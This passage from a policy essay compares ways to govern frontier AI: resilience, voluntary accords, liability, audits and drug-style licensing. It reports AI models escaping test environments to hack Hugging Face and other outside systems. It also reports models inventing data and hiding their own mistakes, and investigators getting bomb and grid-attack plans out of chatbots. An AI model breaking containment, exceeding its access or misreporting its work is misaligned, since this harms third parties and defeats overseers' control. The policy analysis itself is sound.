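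The essay groups licensing with bans on open-weight models and export controls under "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. It argues that such policies will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce them. Licensing would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, and a flaw in one could affect everyone at once, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

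Their alternative is resilience, the ability to keep working after a shock. It includes early warning systems, help for defenders, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also support transparency duties for developers and mandatory incident reports, so they do not oppose every rule on AI development. They admit that encouraging open models, as they propose, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if they are wrong about the future.

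### What has changed since 2025

Kapoor and Narayanan have kept their main conclusion but made its conditions clearer. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed their theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In their reply, they wrote that he accepted their economic argument, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, but thought the risks justified restricting what companies could release. They argued that restrictions would gain only a few months, because open-weight models were just months behind the best closed ones. They had little objection to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

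In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study that possibility. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but still consider resilience the most neglected defence.

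The success of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, the British hacking test, challenges Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about time. They acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A hospital does have to wait, so the slow adoption that is reassuring about unemployment becomes a weakness when the hospital needs to defend itself. They reply that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders gained more from those tools than attackers did. The British test cannot show whether defenders will gain more again, because no one was defending the network.

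Two incidents also cast some doubt on their confidence in human control. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kahn. In September, another internal OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet through a badly configured network, Lorica reported. OpenAI responded to both incidents by pausing some of its training and improving its safeguards, which is largely consistent with the essay's argument. But the first incident harmed another company while the models were still in a research environment, where a law that covers only the use of finished products would not have required any precautions.

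Other evidence supports the essay's claim that safeguards inside a model are unreliable. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a November report by the Government Accountability Office, whose investigators posed as attackers and obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots, each in less than 12 hours. A regulator who approved a model because it usually refused such requests would be making a mistake. But the report's findings do not show that the power grid is prepared for such an attack.

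On recursive self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. The results date from July, before GPT-6 Astra was released. METR's later estimate concerns Anthropic's overall progress, which AI can accelerate by writing code and running experiments even if it cannot yet write a good paper alone. An acceleration of that size may not be the discontinuity Narayanan had in mind, but it makes the qualification "unless and until" more important than it was in July.

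Resilience also depends on the government that sceptics distrust. Kapoor and Narayanan say it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and concede that Washington is not known for doing these well. Protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and small power companies could take more competence than testing the models of a few developers.

### Preparing to act

In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock accept most of these doubts but still want the state to prepare to act. They think governments have been "terrible" at predicting technology and that regulations are hard to change once in place. But they expect a technology of great military importance to bring government control sooner or later, and they think an unprepared government will regulate clumsily. Recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so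 they want governments to start now while avoiding restrictive rules for the time being.

Much of their programme is meant to gather information. Developers would send confidential reports on their models to a federal agency and publish whatever is not sensitive. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They would also add outside audits and protect employees who warn officials of a serious danger, even if no one has broken a law. California's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks covers only those whose job is to manage such risks.

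They would also pay government specialists more and create a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They oppose overriding state laws before Congress has settled on a federal policy, because Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, might never settle on one.

All this would cost taxpayers money, and Winter and Bullock would spend an "almost unlimited" amount, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it. How sensible that is depends on how likely disaster is. If there is a 1% chance of $10 trillion of damage, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it removes a hundredth of the risk. If the chance is 0.01%, the programme would have to remove all of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to both calculations, but they support many of the same measures because they think those measures would be useful whatever happened.

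A sceptic may worry that officials with more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously and rely on elected politicians to keep the agencies in check. They leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. Their plan is therefore harder to abuse but less useful in a sudden crisis, when officials might know that a model was dangerous but have no clear legal power to stop its release.

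They also recommend "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met and could fill the gap. Congress could decide now that an agency may delay a model if tests show that it gives novices substantial help in making a pandemic virus. Developers of other models would face no new restriction, and the agency could not use the power for political purposes without misrepresenting the test. Legislators would still have to define "substantial help", but that is a narrower task than defining superintelligence, and they could do it before an emergency.

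## Self-regulation, outside audits and liability as an alternative

Winter and Bullock want the state to prepare for powers it may need later. Other sceptics would leave the work to developers, auditors, insurers and courts. The developer knows its models best, so it designs the controls. An outside auditor checks them, an insurer charges careless companies more, and a court makes the developer pay when a model harms someone. Thierer's mix of soft law and existing law is one version of this approach, and it is close to current American policy. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when six companies signed a safety accord in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

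The arrangement would avoid several problems with regulators. A company can fix a weak control in a day, while a legislature may take years to amend a bad rule. Companies can try different methods and copy the ones that work, so nobody has to guess the right standard in advance. A private auditor also has no power to delay a model's release because a president dislikes its answers.

### The White House Accord

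On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

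| Layer | Its task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
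| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, if possible |

Banks manage risk similarly, with risk officers who check the traders and auditors who check the risk officers. The design addresses a weakness of self-regulation, where the people who want to release a product may also decide whether it is safe. Under the accord, an engineer's warning could reach directors who have no release date to meet. The accord also calls for an outside audit, which California's SB 53 does not.

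But the pact has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

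A company could therefore meet every December deadline before its auditor had started work. The auditor might also have little to check against at first, because the minimum standards, which each company writes for itself, are not due until a month later.

The accord may still have a little legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it would risk a lawsuit. The commission would have to show that a particular claim was false, which is easy if a company says it has an auditor and has none, but hard if it merely says its controls are robust. According to the accord's text, Congress might also eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

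### How liability rewards care

Liability is meant to supply the penalty that the accord lacks. American courts mostly judge accidents by negligence, and Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a developer could properly isolate its test network for $2 million, and that without isolation there is a 5% chance that a model will escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a developer that skips the precaution is negligent and must pay if the accident happens.

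Under strict liability, the developer pays for the damage whether or not it was careful. It still has a reason to spend the $2 million, because that saves it $5 million on average. The advantage is that the court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, which a judge may have little idea how to do for frontier models. The disadvantage, which Reason's writers feared, is that a careful developer might give up a useful product because it could not afford the rare accident.

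Either rule works best when nobody else's decision comes between the developer and the harm. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the developer will argue that the criminal is to blame. If the model breaks in during the developer's own tests, the developer was running the model and has no criminal to blame.

Insurance can turn a remote risk of a lawsuit into an annual bill. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of a $500 million claim. An insurer must charge at least $5 million a year for the cover. If better controls would halve the risk and the insurer can confirm their use, the premium could fall to $2.5 million, and the developer would save money as long as the controls cost less than $2.5 million a year. Insurance also lets victims collect more than a small company owns.

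The insurer has to check how careful its customers are, though, because an insured company has less reason to be careful. Insurers have sometimes done this very well. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect its customers' boilers when boilers often exploded and the government did little about it. Several start-ups now offer a similar combination of audits and insurance for AI agents.

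Insurers learned what made boilers dangerous because boilers exploded often, but they have few large AI claims to learn from. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week, whereas boilers exploded one at a time. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent, because private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and had the government bear part of the cost.

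A company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover, and no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a way round this in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024). When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. Suppose an escaped model does $5 million of damage, and the same carelessness carried a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. In its simplest form, Weil's method would add $100 million in punitive damages, which is 0.1% of $100 billion.

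This would make developers pay for risks while they still have the money. But a court would have to estimate the 0.1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can know that kind of number. The award in the example would also be 20 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Legislators would probably have to write Weil's rule into law. Even then, a disaster with no smaller accident before it would leave nobody to collect from.

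### What private verifiers add

Courts and insurers both need someone who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market for this in "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety" (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay higher salaries than a government agency could.

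The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills derive from this idea. The state must license them and withdraw the licences of lax ones, so they move the technical work out of government more than they replace government supervision. The accord includes auditors but no system for licensing them.

A licence matters because the company under inspection usually chooses and pays the inspector. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement in "Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors" (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,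 paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Pollution is easier to measure than the risk that a model will escape, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the government's testing of frontier models. It recommends giving independent assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. These centres do not depend on developers' money, so they have no stake in the result.

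Audits and liability can also conflict. Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit. That gives developers a good reason to volunteer for one, but if the auditor was too lenient, anyone harmed as a result also loses their legal remedy. A court could avoid this by treating a passed audit as evidence of care that other evidence could outweigh.

### The promises of 2023

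The accord is the second set of safety promises that AI companies have made at the White House. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models for dangers, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI to help solve society's greatest problems. They were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

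Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done to meet their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met that indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

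The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The five companies that later also signed the accord averaged about 71%, above the overall average. SpaceX and xAI were not part of the 2023 group.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. They did best on marking AI-generated content, with 92%, but that score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and earned the points automatically.

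A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights very well and say nothing, since describing the protection could help a thief, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but might have done so anyway because such reports are good advertising. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the company making them, and let the public verify the results. The accord's December dates make it more precise than the 2023 commitments, and it focuses on frontier companies and their suppliers, but it gives the public no better way to verify the results.

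### Models that got out during testing

In 2026 several developers found that models under test had reached other people's computer systems. The table lists the main incidents and failures and how each became public.

| Company | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July, models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | In four cases, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission | Anthropic |
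| Meta | A model reached beyond its test environment | Meta, by early August |
| OpenAI | Executives set aside two employees' warnings about monitoring | The New York Times, from emails |
| OpenAI | Security flaws exposed staff messages, source code and users' chats | Independent researchers found them and The New York Times reported them |
| Anthropic | A safeguard against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap | Anthropic, in its August risk report |

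Google has disclosed a similar incident, and Google, Meta and Anthropic all said that their models had attacked outside systems without the company's knowledge, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times. The controls in the accord's first layer are supposed to catch such attacks, but the companies seem to have discovered them only afterwards, and then told the public. METR, the independent evaluator, also briefly investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack.

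OpenAI has had the most incidents of this kind. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 杨 (2026) reported that in more than ten cases the company's systems did things nobody had told them to do, including trying to break into American government websites, inventing data and hiding their own mistakes.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published the day the companies signed the accord, reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Independent researchers who later reported flaws in OpenAI's systems said the company had at first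 dismissed them too. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced some staff concerns about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly on flaws that researchers find. He conceded that its safety work had to improve faster. OpenAI also paused training, and in September it took the expensive step of cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

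The emails clearly illustrate the pressure that supporters of supervision describe, in which a release date outweighs a precaution. The accord's board committee might prevent this kind of failure if the internal team passed such warnings on. Liability might also have helped. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit against OpenAI, and compared the affair to the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). In the best-known Pinto case, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages after seeing evidence that Ford knew of the danger, though the judge reduced the sum to $3.5 million. Such cases may teach companies to heed written warnings, but they may also lead companies to discourage employees from writing them.

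### An outside assessor at Anthropic

Anthropic has given an outside evaluator perhaps more access than any other developer has, so its dealings with METR are a good test of what voluntary audits can do. METR began with a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over its report. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated AI research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. A staff survey, for instance, was too small and too coarsely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

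The terms of the next review were stricter for METR, the reviewer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explained that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known that a review existed.

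For its largest assessment, METR spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That removes the main problem in the Gujarat experiment, but METR still depended on Anthropic's permission, and the company could refuse individual requests. METR also did not try the unreleased models itself.

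METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but METR's staff would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's combined benchmark score gave a figure of 1.9, while other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers therefore need the remaining evidence to judge the conclusion, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, and much of its reasoning for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

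METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had a safety reason as well as a commercial one for keeping the details from competitors, since publishing a method for accelerating AI research would intensify the AI race. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

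The assessors could also compare Anthropic's public account with its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa wrote that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

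The difference of 0.03 matters mainly because two is the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when the company observes or expects a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic believed its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public statement may have been an honest best guess. Still, the company set the threshold, measured itself against it, and decided how much of its doubt to publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

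Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. She noted that early that month the company had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such filings, so the law already required these statements to be accurate, unlike those in the August report.

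### Two readings of the disclosures

Defenders of self-regulation can point out that the companies published much of this voluntarily. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report on a break-in that injured nobody, unless the model had also deceived its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed such incidents anyway. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reported the previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safeguard and raised its past estimate of the risk. It also gave METR evidence that METR then used to criticise it. A regulator using a subpoena might have had to deal with lawyers instead of researchers willing to explain their data.

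The other reading is that the public learned of each problem after it had happened, and learned only what the company chose to release. OpenAI's disclosure did not help Hugging Face avoid the attack. The employees' warnings might have helped, but they reached the public through a leak. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, but still urged Congress to subpoena the evidence.

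The first reading is right about honesty after an accident, at least among these companies, and the second is right about prevention. Neither side knows how many incidents went unreported, because a developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may have kept them secret. OpenAI and Anthropic suffered bad publicity partly because they reported their failures, and this uncertainty would have let a rival that kept silent look better than either. A legal duty to report would make the silent company disclose its failures too, while leaving every company free to decide which AI systems to release.

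The incidents give less support to advance approval, because the models got out during testing, before a law like MONITOR, which requires approval only for release, would have applied. Inspectors inside the company, as in the SAFE draft, might have backed the two OpenAI employees. A good private auditor with access to the tests and the right to publish might have done so too, but under the accord each company decides whether its auditor gets that access or that right.

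## What advance approval costs: evidence from medicines, nuclear power, aviation and data protection

Outside China, frontier developers have little experience of formal licensing, so nobody has good data on what it would cost them. Both sides therefore argue from other industries. Kevin Hassett's suggestion that officials treat new models like drugs revived the comparison with medicines. Economists have spent fifty years trying to measure the harm that drug approval prevents and the benefits lost because of it.

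### Medicines and the drug lag

Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use the term "drug lag" for the time Americans wait for a medicine that patients elsewhere can already get. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* begins with beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. According to Chilson and Thierer, the FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They say that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials escape blame for this "invisible graveyard", but are blamed at once if they approve a harmful drug. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner quoted by Econlib, complained that Congress had held countless hearings criticising the agency for approving drugs.

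The estimate of lives lost goes back to 1978, when the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that one beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its British maker had already withdrawn it from general use. Other beta blockers protected heart patients without that side effect, and in 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for survivors of heart attacks. Approving a safer beta blocker sooner could have saved many people, but a faster FDA might have approved practolol first. American doctors could also prescribe another beta blocker, propranolol, "off-label", for uses the FDA had not yet approved, so the delay kept fewer patients from treatment than the approval dates suggest.

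*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good, based on comparisons with off-label prescribing, with foreign countries and with the years before 1962. Until then a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. In 1962 Congress required proof that the drug worked, removed the deadline and gave the FDA control over trials on people.

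The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tested whether patients gained from the change. He first used the pre-1962 relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced under the old law. His model predicted about 41 a year, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

To judge whether the missing drugs would have been useful, Peltzman looked at how sales of new drugs changed as doctors gained experience with them. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, sales of those drugs should have fallen once doctors learned the truth, but mostly they did not. He put the annual loss from missing drugs at $300–400 million and the cost of weaker price competition at about $50 million. These losses were partly offset because patients wasted perhaps $100–150 million less on ineffective drugs,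 though Peltzman thought the true saving was less than half of that. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all American spending on medicines.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed the amendments for the whole decline. Scientists might have used up the easier discoveries, for example, or the thalidomide disaster might have made doctors and companies more cautious. They used Britain for comparison because it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Even treating the entire British decline as unrelated to regulation, they found that the American rules had multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third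 of the total increase. The amendments did reduce innovation, but probably by less than Peltzman claimed.

The length of the wait also depends on how many reviewers an agency can afford. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs that were approved had taken away at most 56,000. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2012 that by the 2000s the FDA was reviewing new medicines faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. Congress had largely ended the lag while keeping the approval requirement. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) warns that the fees also give companies leverage over the agency.

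### Thalidomide and what approval teaches

Supporters of advance approval usually answer with thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the legal deadline each time. The drug never reached American pharmacies, but the company gave it to doctors for loosely supervised trials, and it harmed a small number of American babies.

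As Peltzman pointed out, Kelsey used powers that the FDA already had before 1962. The thalidomide case therefore supports requiring approval for safety, while Peltzman's figures count against the later requirement to prove effectiveness. The AI bills in Congress are closer to the older law, since they concern a model's dangers and not its usefulness. OpenAI's blueprint also resembles the older law, because it lets a developer go ahead if officials miss their deadline. Kelsey's method suggests that officials can work within a deadline, though a developer might reasonably object if they could restart the clock whenever they liked.

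Peltzman left safety out of the 1973 article. His longer study, according to Reason, compared the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide with the losses from two more years of testing, and he reported that unusually harmful and unusually valuable drugs made the balance worse. But a drug mostly harms the patients who take it and their children, while an engineered virus could spread to anyone, and that far larger possible loss could justify a longer wait.

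Approval can also produce knowledge. The AI Now Institute argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that an agency usually demands more evidence than a company would want before launching a product, so the company does more tests. The company also wants a quick decision on its next drug, so it has a reason to be honest with the agency now. These incentives weaken once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do follow-up studies. AI laws that rely mainly on reports after release may have the same problem.

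The FDA and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed medicines that had gone on sale before 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, a finding unwelcome to the industry. Peltzman had found much less waste, but he studied only new chemical formulas and left out combinations of existing drugs, a category that medical experts criticised heavily.

### Whether a drug agency would suit AI

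Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a veto based on the results. They list the conditions that let this work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that developers and customers keep modifying |
| Identifiable companies | Drug makers with departments for dealing with regulators | A few well-known developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
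| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, in trials with many patients | Some harms that have never happened and have no agreed probability |
| Visible development and testing | Hospitals, insurers and other agencies help reveal unapproved drugs | Developers can work privately, though large training runs use data centres that officials could monitor |
| Little danger before release | A failed drug mostly sits on a shelf | Thieves can steal a model during development |

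They consider enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles to approval, but they do not reject it. American drug law began in 1906, when regulators could act against most medicines only after they went on sale, and it took most of a century to reach its present form. Reporting duties and better tests could similarly prepare the way for AI approval. They admit that if regulation develops step by step, the worst accident might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

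The tests have improved since 2024, at least for hacking. The repeated runs on Zero Energy, which clearly succeed or fail, are much closer to the evidence a drug regulator uses. Tests for loss of control remain less reliable.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA methods suit finished applications better than the underlying models, because an application can be tested against a definite purpose. That is sensible for a program that reads hospital scans, but it leaves out models used internally. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval for frontier models and calls for "earnest consideration" of it, but only after extensive preparation by governments.

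### Nuclear power

Opponents of regulation often blame it for stifling the American nuclear industry. Jessica Lovering and colleagues showed in 2016 that reactors begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much to build as those begun in 1967, after adjusting for inflation and excluding interest. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tighter safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant. Rules changed during construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest on their loans in the meantime.

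Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in *Joule* in 2020. More than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers, and safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of reactor containment buildings. But regulators' demands for paperwork probably added to the soft costs by increasing the need for supervision. Utilities also began cancelling orders before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. South Korea licensed its reactors too, but it built similar designs repeatedly and avoided the American increase in costs.

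Losing those plants probably led to more deaths from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal. Nuclear power is therefore better evidence than beta blockers that caution about a rare disaster can kill more people than the disaster would. There is still dispute over how much of the loss to blame on regulators and how much on costs that would have risen anyway.

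An AI developer could face the same problem as the builders if officials changed a standard halfway through a training run. Congress could freeze the rules for each model when its training began. But officials would then have to ignore any danger they discovered later, or keep an emergency exception, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation, where strict certification exists alongside a large industry and a very good safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that air passengers worldwide faced about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Certification does not explain the whole decline, because airlines also improved their training and investigators learned from each crash.

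Certifying a completely new type of aircraft is also slow, usually taking five to nine years according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer can accept the delay because it may sell the aircraft for decades. Chilson and Thierer point out that an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months, so an aviation-style agency for AI would have to approve models in advance but much faster.

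Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, one faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, and important FAA officials did not know. In 2020 a House committee concluded that Boeing had concealed crucial information and that the FAA had supervised Boeing badly. After the first crash, the agency's analysts had estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the aircraft fly until after the second crash.

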